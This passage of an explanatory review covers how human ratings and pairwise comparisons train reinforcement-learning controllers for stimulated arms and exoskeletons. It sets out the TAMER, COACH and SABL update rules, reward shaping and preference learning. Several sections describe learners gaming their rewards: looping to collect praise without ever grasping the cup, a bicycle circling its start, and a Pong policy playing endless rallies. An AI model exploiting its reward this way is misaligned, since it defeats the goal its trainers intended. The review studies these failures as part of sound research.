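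The gap between 98% and 43% comes from an uneven comparison, because the fixed controller had no chance to adapt to the weakened muscles. The group did not test controllers trained on automated reward this way, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the ratings. Human-trained controllers also overshot almost exactly as far as the fixed one. That comparison is rough, because the averages leave out reaches in which the hand never got to the target zone, and the omitted reaches may have differed between controllers.

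### Inconsistent and strict judges

A person who gives different scores to the same movement might train a worse controller. To measure consistency, the group recorded 50 reaches and had each person rate them at the start and end of every session, which produced ten ratings of each reach per person. A person's consistency score was the standard deviation of their ten ratings of a reach, averaged over the 50 reaches.

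These scores had no detectable relationship with how well each person's controller performed at the end of training (ρ = 0.03, p = 0.93). Jagodnik and colleagues concluded that the learner does not seem sensitive to how consistent the ratings are, provided they contain useful information. With only ten people, however, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so the study can rule out a very strong relationship but could easily have missed a moderate one.

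The judges also differed in generosity. Four gave scores about as positive as the program's, while the other six were stricter, and two of those gave more negative than positive ratings overall. Again, the group found no link between a judge's generosity and the controller's success. This makes sense for an actor-critic learner, because the critic learns a person's typical score and the temporal-difference error then mostly reflects departures from it. A strict judge who gives 0 to good reaches and −2 to bad ones makes much the same distinction as a generous one who gives +2 and 0.

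The ratings did not reliably rise as the controllers improved. Between the first and last sessions, the average rating rose by 0.47 points among the generous judges and by 0.05 among the strict ones. Three of the ten people gave lower ratings in the last session than in the first, even though success rates had gone up. The program's scores rose steadily because it rewarded success directly.

### Did the controllers come to suit their judges?

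The flat ratings cast some doubt on the idea that the controllers learned what people wanted, because a controller rewarded with someone's ratings should earn higher ratings as it learns. Perhaps the judges raised their standards as the arm improved, or perhaps they cared about qualities that the controllers failed to learn. The recorded reaches could help to decide between these explanations. If a person gave the same recording a lower score in the fifth session than in the first, their standards had risen. The group reported only how much the ratings of the recording varied, not whether they fell.

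The final test measured success, speed and overshoot, all of which an engineer can compute, and did not measure personal taste. The program that computed two of these measures trained slightly better controllers than people did. The study therefore shows that people's ratings can train a controller for this arm, but not that each controller came to suit the person who trained it. To test that directly, each judge could compare their own controller with someone else's without knowing which was which.

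The human ratings may have helped because they gave the learner information about whether each reach had ended well. Their size may also have mattered, because a reward of up to 40 points produces much larger updates than the fractions of a point in the automated reward. Some of the advantage could therefore come from faster learning, regardless of what the ratings conveyed. The study had no condition in which the ratings were shuffled among reaches, which would have separated the effect of their size from the effect of their content.

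The steep discounting makes it doubtful that this learner could pick up a preference about the path. If a judge gives +2 to a smooth reach and −1 to a jerky one, and both end with the hand resting on the target, the two scores arrive in the same state and the critic averages them. Half a second earlier, when the movements differed, the discounted difference between the scores is only 60 × 0.8²⁵, or about 0.2 points. The critic also keeps traces of recent states, which may help a little, but the actor's update credits only the variation being tried when the score arrives. A judgement about smoothness would therefore mostly add noise to the critic's estimate of the value of reaching the target.

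Later work from the same laboratory confirms that no human is needed to judge whether the arm reached its target. Crowder, Abreu and Kirsch (2021), in *Hindsight Experience Replay Improves Reinforcement Learning*, used the same simulated arm without human ratings or a controller to copy. Their learner gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.1 points at every step, plus a small penalty for muscle effort. The arm earned the success reward so rarely that it learned very little from it alone, and it hit about 10% of its targets.

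They then added hindsight experience replay, a method that learns from misses. If the hand ends up 20 centimetres to the left of the target, the learner also stores the attempt as a successful reach to that spot. With this method, controllers hit almost 100% of targets, even with the muscles at half their normal strength. At half strength, the controllers needed 25 to 30 minutes of simulated movement to learn, whereas the 2,500 reaches in the human-rating study add up to 83 minutes.

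Crowder and colleagues also criticise rewards that reflect people's intuitions about good movement. Like Xia and colleagues, they point out that a person with an impairment may need an unusual movement, which such a reward could stop the learner from finding. This is a fair objection to using onlookers' ratings to teach an arm to reach. It is weaker once the arm can reach and the question is which of several workable movements the user prefers. For example, their trained arm reached its targets in about 0.3 seconds, which may be faster than a user wants their own arm to move. Crowder and colleagues themselves wanted a training method that could later account for a user preferring one controller to another.

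### Coded scores first, personal ratings later

Because human scores and coded pseudo-human scores gave similar results, Jagodnik and colleagues proposed training each controller in simulation with pseudo-human scores until it performs reaching movements well, and only then connecting it to a user's arm. The user would then rate its movements in daily life, alongside the computed reward. The group presented this as progress towards human-machine teaming. Pre-training would spare the user the early stage, when the movements are too poor to be useful.

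Training on the program's scores before a user's ratings creates another difficulty. The critic learns to predict high scores. If a strict user then gives 0 to reaches that used to earn +2, good movements will score below the critic's predictions until it adjusts, and the actor may meanwhile drift away from a policy that worked. The group acknowledged that the two kinds of reward have very different properties and that nobody had tested whether their learner could switch between them. Earlier research on combining human and computed rewards had succeeded only with careful tuning.

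The user's arm will also differ from the simulated one. The 2016 study kept the weakened muscles at a constant half strength, while real muscles tire, go into spasm and grow stronger with training. Some may hardly respond at all. *Achieving Practical Functional Electrical Stimulation-Driven Reaching Motions in an Individual with Tetraplegia*, a dissertation, explains that a spinal cord injury can damage the nerve cells that connect directly to the muscles, and that each person is left with different muscle capabilities. Controllers developed with healthy volunteers therefore don't transfer directly. After pre-training, the learner would have to adapt to the user's body and preferences at the same time, and it would be unclear from a low rating which of the two had caused the problem.

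### Tests in people with paralysis

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a paralysed person's ratings trained a reinforcement learning controller for their own stimulated arm. The abstract of Jagodnik's research fellowship, on the grants website Grantome, describes a planned second stage that would apply reinforcement learning to stimulators implanted in paralysed people, but none of the three papers listed with it reports such a trial. Other researchers have continued in simulation. *Towards AI-controlled FES-restoration of arm movements* (2023), for example, extends reinforcement learning from movements in a plane to reaching in three dimensions.

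The wider field also tests relatively few people with paralysis. *Optimal control driven functional electrical stimulation* (2025) reviews 44 studies of a different approach, which calculates the best stimulation from a mathematical model. Half of these studies used only simulations. The other half involved 87 people, 19 of whom had a spinal cord injury, and stimulated only two muscles on average.

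*A Novel Functional Electrical Stimulation-Induced Cycling Controller Using Reinforcement Learning* (Coelho-Magalhães, Azevedo Coste and Resende-Martins, 2022) describes how a person with a complete spinal cord injury rode a cycle while a reinforcement learning controller adjusted the electrical stimulation of their legs. The goal was to keep the pedals turning at a set speed, which a sensor can measure. *Electrical stimulation can restore ability to move limbs* (Brown University, 2026) describes a more recent project that used machine learning to personalise spinal cord stimulation by searching for patterns that produced the researchers' target muscle activity in each participant. Both systems adapted to a person's body without using that person's opinion as the goal.

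Human judgement has played a larger part in research on spinal stimulation, which activates the nerve circuits below an injury instead of individual muscles. In *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017) helped two people with paralysed legs to practise standing. Neither video nor recordings of muscle activity gave a satisfactory measure of how well they stood, so clinicians watched and said which of two stimulation patterns worked better. An algorithm used 414 of these comparisons to search thousands of patterns. For one patient, its shortlist included every pattern that clinicians had found by hand, and others that also worked well. The search did not use the patients' own preferences.

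The closest test of the proposal to personalise stimulation with the user's own judgement comes from a trial of implanted spinal stimulators. *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation* (Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) reports on five people who had no voluntary movement below their injuries before treatment. Each day at home, they used one setting for leg exercises and other activities, and in the evening said whether they preferred it to the previous day's. Once a month, an algorithm used their answers to choose new settings to try. It adjusted the frequency and length of the electrical pulses, while participants controlled the strength themselves. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people's scoring scales tend to drift.

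The fitted models predicted 65.6% of new comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Their predictions also correlated with how well participants performed a movement task. These results are modest evidence that paralysed people's judgements contain information that an algorithm can use to adjust a stimulator. Tuning the stimulator was still a much easier problem than the one Jagodnik and colleagues studied, because the algorithm tuned two numbers over many months, whereas an arm controller has to choose six stimulation levels 50 times a second.

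In *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives*, Singh, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) later analysed six participants from the same trial. The settings the participants preferred were mostly in a fairly narrow range, from 28 to 44 pulses a second. The researchers had earlier noticed that the total electrical activity of the leg muscles levelled off after six months of stimulation and even declined, although control of movement had subjectively improved. If the reward had been based only on increasing muscle activity, those later months would have been scored as a failure.

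## What a human rating tells the learner

The learners built by Pilarski and colleagues and by Jagodnik and colleagues both treated a person's rating as reward, so they were designed to collect as many good ratings as possible over time. But someone who presses "good" may only mean that the last movement was right, or that it was better than the arm's usual attempts. Each meaning needs its own algorithm, and a learner that uses the wrong algorithm can lose a skill its user was happy with.

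### Three update rules

Suppose that a person gives the rating h after the learner takes action a in state s. A learner that treats h as reward can keep an *action value*, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted rating that will follow from that action. It corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, with the value of the best next action, a′, in place of V(s′). A missing rating counts as zero.

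TAMER treats h as a verdict on what the learner has just done. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive person has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the learner has no need to add up future ratings. It fits a reward model, Ĥ, and always picks the action with the highest predicted rating. With one adjustable number per action, the update is:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

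TAMER skips the update when the person is silent, because they may have stopped watching or be satisfied.

COACH treats h as a statement that the action was better or worse than the learner's current habit. The technical name for this difference is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the learner can expect if it follows its present policy. In an actor-critic learner, the temporal-difference error δ is an estimate of the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that if people's ratings are already advantages, the learner can do without a critic and put h where δ used to be:

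θ ← θ + αh ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s)

θ stands for the policy's weights and π(a|s) for the probability of choosing a. The fraction gives the direction in which to change the weights to make a more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Once the learner always chooses a good action, V(s) equals Q(s, a) and the advantage is zero. A person who stops praising a skill after the arm has learned it is rating as COACH expects.

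### When the praise stops

Suppose an arm can reach for a cup jerkily or smoothly. Each reach ends the attempt, so no later ratings follow from it, and α is 0.5. The person is pleased that the arm reaches the cup at all and gives two jerky reaches +2 each. The arm then happens to make three smooth reaches, which also earn +2 each.

In the summed-reward learner, the value of a jerky reach has risen from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, and the value of a smooth reach has risen to 1.75. TAMER predicts the same values. For COACH, the example uses the simpler variant that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on a robot, which adds αh directly to a preference for the action. The preferences are now 2 for jerky and 3 for smooth, which gives a 73% chance of a smooth reach under the usual conversion to probabilities.

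By now the person takes smooth reaches for granted. The table shows what happens if they ignore the next one or give it a +1 out of politeness.

| Learner | After the early praise | After silence | After +1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Smooth 1.75, jerky 1.5 | Smooth 0.875, so it goes back to jerky | Smooth 1.375, so it goes back to jerky |
| TAMER | Smooth 1.75, jerky 1.5 | No change | Smooth 1.375, so it goes back to jerky |
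| COACH | 73% smooth | No change | 82% smooth |

TAMER can handle a lack of feedback, but weak praise can lead it to prefer the worse movement. When a person rates a smooth reach +1 and TAMER predicted a higher rating, it lowers its estimate for smooth reaches. That estimate falls below the one for jerky reaches, which has not been updated since the person gave high ratings more easily.

COACH has a different weakness because it adds up praise. Ten early ratings of +2 for jerky reaches would have outweighed the three for smooth reaches until the person began to criticise the jerky ones. In this variant, someone who praises every reach out of habit also strengthens whichever kind the arm already makes most often.

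MacGlashan and colleagues produced the TAMER failure on a real wheeled robot. They used many rapid reward presses to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot then drove forward.

The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately gave less praise as each behaviour improved. The demonstration shows that COACH suits a person who rates this way, but not how many people rate this way.

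### Standards that move

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people rate relative to past behaviour by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on certain cells, and people rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. On its first two crossings, it cut through the forbidden cells, took a needlessly long detour around them, or took the best route. On the third crossing, it always took the detour.

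The first step of that third crossing was therefore identical for everyone, but people rated it differently depending on what they had seen before. Those who had seen the dog break the rules gave the step an average of 9.8. Those who had already seen the detour gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. The last two averages differed significantly from the first but not from each other. Fatigue can't explain the result, because a tired trainer would press less often, not switch from praise to criticism.

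The result is a problem for any algorithm that assumes a movement has one fixed rating. The ratings don't exactly match the advantage either. When a dog takes the detour every time, the detour is no worse than its usual behavior, so its advantage is zero, yet these people clearly disapproved. They were probably comparing the dog's route with the one they wanted as well as with its past behavior.

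### What silence means

People also differ in when they respond. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared around the screen. In 125 of 227 training sessions, they usually praised correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, in 6 they usually criticised errors and ignored successes, and in 3 they rarely responded at all.

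The proportions depend on who is rating. The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Among paid online workers who trained the same dog, 85% of sessions included regular responses to both right and wrong moves, and 14% relied mainly on praise.

If a person usually praises correct moves, their silence suggests an error. Loftin and colleagues turned this into a formula with three quantities: μ₊, the chance that the person stays silent after a move they consider right; μ₋, the same chance after a move they consider wrong; and ε, the chance that they misjudge the move. The probability of silence is then:

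- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the move was right
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if the move was wrong

For a person who mainly praises, μ₊ might be 0.1 and μ₋ 0.9. If ε is also 0.1, silence follows 18% of right moves and 82% of wrong ones. A learner that starts with a 50% estimate that a move was right should lower it to 18% after one silence. For a person who mainly criticises, with the two μ values swapped, silence should raise the estimate to 82%.

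The group built this model into a learner called SABL and compared it with two learners that averaged ratings as numbers. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the averaging learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted silence as zero. The gain came from treating each response as evidence about the correct move that could be wrong, and perhaps from counting only the last response to each move, which let people correct a mistake. It did not come from interpreting silence, because the version of SABL in this test assumed that people were equally likely to be silent after right and wrong moves.

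A second study did test the value of silence. I-SABL, a version of SABL that works out each person's habits during training, reached a perfect policy in significantly fewer moves than plain SABL. Most people in that study mainly gave praise, so the learner could infer a lot from their silences.

In the cup example, this method could still wrongly count silence as a sign of error if someone has praised nearly every good reach and then stops because the arm has learned. I-SABL might revise its estimate of the person's habits in time, but it assumes that those habits stay the same throughout training. In the first volunteer study, about 15% of sessions did not fit that assumption.

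### Praise that keeps a task from finishing

Most trainers praise more than they criticise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that, of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive the underpowered car out of its valley, 45 had given more praise than criticism and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines in a game, but even their trainers had mostly praised them. The strictest of Jagodnik and colleagues' judges was an exception to this habit.

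For a learner that sums ratings, generous praise can make finishing a task a mistake. Suppose a person gives an arm +1 for moving to the cup, nothing for drawing back, and +5 for grasping it, which ends the attempt. When the hand is beside the cup, grasping is worth 5. Drawing back and approaching again, for ever, earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With a discount γ of 0.99, that is worth

0.99/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

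so the learner never grasps the cup. Criticising each retreat with −0.5 only reduces the value of the loop to about 25. A more short-sighted learner behaves better. With γ at 0.9 the loop is worth 4.7, just less than the grasp, and TAMER avoids the problem because it compares only the next ratings, 5 and 0.

Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. They used a model of the ratings from each of the 19 people who had trained the car as the reward for a new learner. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 learners ended with the worst possible performance, although each received more predicted praise per attempt than it did with γ = 0.

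Those people had originally trained a short-sighted program, and they might have rated a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 online workers each train a simulated robot live to find water in a maze of 30 squares. Each robot used one of five discounts from 0 to 1. Fewer robots learned to reach the water reliably at higher discounts, and the difference between discounts of 0 and 1 was very clear (p = 0.0006). Robots that never reached the water had received a larger share of praise than successful ones with the same discount. Some trainers adapted, and at discounts of 0.99 or 1, most gave more criticism than praise. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of ratings contained at least one loop that earned net praise.

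People also praise in anticipation. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trainers rewarded good actions they expected to see instead of the ones they had just seen. All three update rules credit what has already happened, so praise given as the hand nears the cup rewards being near the cup, which makes the loop more attractive.

Lowering all the ratings until they are negative would stop the loops, but the learner would then learn to end every attempt as soon as possible, even by knocking the cup over. Knox and Stone rejected this because the trainer could no longer teach it which endings are good.

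Their remedy was to stop treating the goal as the end of the task. In a second version of the maze, the robot went back to the start after reaching the water and could go on earning praise. In the cup example, grasping and starting again would earn 6 points every two moves, while hovering would earn 1. With about 20 trainers for each discount, the discount no longer made much difference as long as it was below 1.

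Far-sighted learners then coped better with new situations. Knox and Stone took robots that had learned the route and started them from each of ten squares outside it. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no robot with γ below 0.9 did. Summed ratings can therefore teach a learner what the person wants to achieve, not only which moves they like. That would be valuable in a prosthesis, whose user can't rate every movement in every situation.

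However, these robots recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is impossible for a device with a vast number of states. When Knox and Stone used a learner that mostly updated nearby squares, the median number of moves needed to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than unvisited ones, whose values were still zero. For current applications, they recommend short-sighted learning.

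The design of the two arm studies largely protected them from this problem. Jagodnik and colleagues gave one score at the end of a reach of fixed length, so delaying could not increase the arm's reward. Pilarski and colleagues used a γ of 0.99, but they updated every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Potential-based reward shaping, which Mathewson and Pilarski suggested for inconsistent ratings, comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). With discounting, and with Φ(s) for the score, or *potential*, of state s, the extra reward for a step is:

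F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem, that this extra reward never changes which policies are best, follows from adding up the extra rewards along a path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if discounting shrinks the last term to zero or the final state has zero potential. Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of those plans doesn't change.

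In lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If every move in the right direction earns 3 extra points, riding forward and back gains 2 − 1 = 1 point, so with no discounting the cyclist scores most by repeating this forever and never arriving. If the extra points are instead the change in a potential that rises through 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, each move back loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, and the round trip loses 2 points overall. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for heading towards its goal but not punished for heading away, rode in circles around its starting point.

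Human ratings don't normally have this form. To fit it when γ is close to 1, a person who gives +1 as the hand approaches the cup would have to give about −1 whenever it draws back by the same route, so that no loop earns anything. Knox and Stone's 35 sets of ratings with positive circuits break this rule. A fixed potential also requires the same extra reward every time the learner makes the same step, but the people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' dog even changed the sign of their ratings. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward that lacks this form may lead to a worse policy.

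The theorem also assumes that another reward already defines the task. If ratings are the only reward, there is no original goal to preserve.

The theorem connects to COACH when the potential Φ(s) is V(s), the true value of each state under the best policy. The total reward for a step is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is also the temporal-difference error. On average, it is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so a learner could choose well by looking only one step ahead. But a person who rated this way would never praise, only criticise departures from the best action, which is close to the opposite of what most of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers did.

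### Which meaning later research supports

Later theory has moved away from treating a rating as ordinary reward, but it has also found faults in COACH. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed how COACH behaves when people's feedback expresses reward, agreement with a desired policy, or advantage. They found that it could settle on poor behaviour in all three cases, even though it was designed for advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three, which makes it useful when nobody knows in advance what a new user will mean by "good".

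Two recent surveys favour treating human feedback as an advantage. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) judges that the advantage better reflects how people's feedback changes as a robot learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main theoretical contribution of this research as the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. Both draw on the earlier studies, so they add little independent evidence about how people rate.

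Some recent robot experiments use human reactions decoded from brain activity as reward, including the response that occurs when someone notices an error. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated arm had to pick up and place an object while avoiding obstacles. Training on decoded brain signals worked much better than training on a reward that came only rarely, and about as well as training on a detailed computed reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) found the signals useful even from people whose reactions the decoder classified only slightly better than chance.

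*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used signals from 12 people to speed up a robot's learning of a similar task, which it could eventually learn from its rare task reward alone. These results show that noisy human reactions can help a learner towards a known goal, but not that summing the reactions would be safe if they were the only definition of the goal.

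*CueLearner* (2025) avoids part of the problem by asking people how the robot should change an action instead of how good the action was. In simulation, learning from this relative feedback took significantly fewer human labels than learning from scores.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed training a prosthetic arm like Pilarski and colleagues' with COACH and testing whether it does better than when the key presses count as reward. The most informative version of this test would let users stop pressing keys once they were satisfied, then measure whether the arm kept the movements they had taught it.

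## Learning from comparisons instead of scores

People's ratings depend on what they have seen before, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with a virtual dog. People also use rating scales differently. The eight people who rated simulated movements for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used between 4 and 12 levels. A comparison needs no scale, because the wearer only has to say which of two settings felt better. From these answers, an algorithm infers a hidden value for each setting, which researchers call its *utility*.

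### Is comparing easier?

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave online workers seven tasks, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others only said which of two distances was longer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

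People made fewer errors in every task when they compared items directly than when they scored them. The error rates were 17% for comparisons and 46% for scores when judging distances, and 6% and 18% when judging the areas of circles. The advantage was much smaller in the two tasks with no right answer, where "error" meant disagreement between people. It was 2 percentage points for judging advertising taglines and 5 for judging the relevance of images. Those two tasks are the most like judging comfort. The researchers explain the overall pattern by suggesting that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

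In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), people rated sensations that ultrasound produced on their skin, then compared the ones they had rated similarly. The comparisons revealed differences that the ratings had missed, and the paper describes them as less sensitive to what the person had felt earlier. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), even a carefully trained person's rating scale can shift from one day to the next.

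However, comparing isn't always less work. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people judged one- to two-second videos of simulated robots. They made about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found comparing more demanding. The ratings were just "good" or "bad", and each comparison meant watching two videos. When the videos looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which used animated gestures, comparing was about 6 seconds faster per page, but people showed no clear preference for either method.

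A wearer can compare each new setting with the previous one, so each comparison needs only one new trial. However, the wearer has the extra work of remembering how the previous setting felt.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison such as "the second felt better" doesn't show how much better the second was, or whether either was good. White and colleagues point out that a person who sees only poor options can say which is better but not that all of them are bad. An algorithm could therefore select the best of twenty painful settings without any indication that they were all painful.

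Comparing may also change what people judge. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores for language-model answers both one at a time and side by side. The two methods gave different results for which answer was better in 58% of 500 cases, and the paper suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see a pair. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models used as judges, warns that comparisons magnify small and often unimportant differences, such as tone. A wearer comparing two nearly identical device settings might likewise choose based on the sound of the motor.

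Researchers can recover some of the missing information by asking people for more detail. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a slider that people use to show how strongly they prefer one option, and labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" that they add to their comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) recommends simple ratings early, to separate good options from bad ones, and comparisons later, to rank the good ones.

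### From answers to utilities

People sometimes contradict themselves, so an algorithm needs a model of how noisy answers arise. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their utilities, u:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The probability is 50% if the utilities are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) explains where such formulas come from. Each time a person tries an option, they feel its utility plus some random noise, and they choose whichever option feels better. Gumbel-distributed noise leads to the formula above, and normally distributed noise leads to a very similar curve, the probit.

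Suppose a wearer tries three strengths of push from a hip exoskeleton: gentle, medium and strong. They choose medium over gentle in three of four comparisons, and gentle over strong in three of four. The odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, which the model matches with a utility difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. If gentle has a utility of 0, medium has 1.1 and strong has −1.1. The wearer has never compared medium with strong, but the model can predict the result. The utility difference of 2.2 gives odds of 9 to 1, so the wearer should choose medium 90% of the time.

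The wearer now compares medium with strong and picks strong. No utilities can match all three results exactly, so the algorithm finds the ones that make the nine answers together most probable: 0.34 for medium, 0 for gentle and −0.34 for strong. The order hasn't changed, but because there are so few answers, this one surprising choice lowers the estimated chance that medium beats strong from 90% to 66%.

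Adding 10 to all three utilities would leave every prediction the same, so the comparisons can't show whether any option is good in absolute terms. They also don't record how strongly the wearer prefers one option to another. The model assigns a large difference in utility when someone answers consistently, so a wearer who reliably notices a trivial difference will look the same as one who finds the worse option unbearable.

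### Searching a few settings

Researchers use comparisons to tune a few settings of an existing controller, such as the timing and strength of a push. They also use comparisons to train a reward model, then use that model to train a whole policy by reinforcement learning.

A search over settings can't try every pair. Even 15 positions of one dial make 105 pairs, and most positions would have few answers or none. A *Gaussian process* addresses this by assuming in advance that similar settings have similar utilities. For two settings x and x′, a common choice for the assumed correlation is:

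k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ determines how far an answer's influence reaches. If the setting is step length and ℓ is 3 centimetres, the utilities of two step lengths 1 centimetre apart have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation falls to 0.61 at 3 centimetres and almost zero at 10. The algorithm combines this assumption with the probability of the person's answers to estimate the utility of every setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. The assumption also keeps the estimates finite. Without it, if a wearer chose medium over gentle in all four comparisons, the estimated difference in utility between them would be infinite.

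The algorithm uses the uncertainty to decide which setting to try next. If it always tried the setting that looked best, it could miss a better one elsewhere. If it always tried the most uncertain setting, the wearer would spend much of the session in bad ones. *Posterior sampling* balances these two approaches. The algorithm randomly draws a utility curve that is plausible given the answers so far, then tries the setting where that curve peaks. Early in the session, the plausible curves differ widely, so the settings do too. As the wearer gives more answers, the curves become more similar and the algorithm increasingly tries settings near the wearer's favourites.

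Other rules calculate the value of a question directly. Bıyık selects the comparison whose answer should provide the most information about the person's reward. A simpler rule selects the question most likely to improve the final choice if the session ended right after it. Goldberger and Rudi object that this rule gives no value to a question whose answer can't change the current favourite, even if that answer would make later questions more useful. Their method first reduces uncertainty about the options near the cut-off between selection and rejection, and switches to the simpler rule only near the end.

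### Training a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that comparisons could teach complex behaviour from scratch. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign a reward to every moment of a clip. The sum of these rewards, R, takes the place of utility in the Bradley-Terry model:

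P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. The penalty is about 0.1 when P is 90% and 2.3 when P is 10%. The group also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

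The policy trained on the predicted rewards while the system sent new pairs of clips to people and the reward model learned from their answers. To choose the pairs, the group usually trained three reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

With 700 answers, simulated robots learned nearly as well as with the true reward. Results in Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers. The researchers had no reward formula for backflips, but they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do them in less than an hour, using 900 of their own answers.

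Collecting all the answers at the start worked badly. In the game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have judged, so people need to keep judging new clips as the policy changes.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores, but they reported no figures for this. Their experiment testing comparisons against scores used computed answers instead of human ones. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, whose rewards varied greatly in size, but neither method was consistently better in the games.

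The method has had its greatest influence on large language models, which companies train with reward models fitted to people's comparisons of written answers. Comparisons are still used there, and *Elo-Evolve* (2026) estimates that they contain 4.5 times less noise than absolute scores. Recent work in robotics has tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed. For *CRED* (2026), 25 people each made six comparisons per task, and the researchers then ran the resulting reward functions on physical robots.

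Studies of wearable devices mostly use comparisons to search settings, partly because wearers can answer only so many questions. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists exoskeleton studies that tuned two settings in 12 rounds and four in 50, and reports tuning six in 20. People judging Christiano and colleagues' clips took three to five seconds per answer. If a wearer needed a minute of walking to judge each new setting, 700 answers would take almost 12 hours.

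Liu and colleagues add that large collections of preference data are often impractical to gather, especially in rehabilitation. Wearers also can't judge comfort from a recording, because they have to feel it. A policy that learns from scratch moves poorly at first, which is riskier when someone is strapped into the device. The drawback of searching settings is that the controller limits the result. A wearer's answers can move the peak of a push later in the stride, but they can't make the exoskeleton catch a stumble if its controller has no such response.

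### A full example: CoSpar

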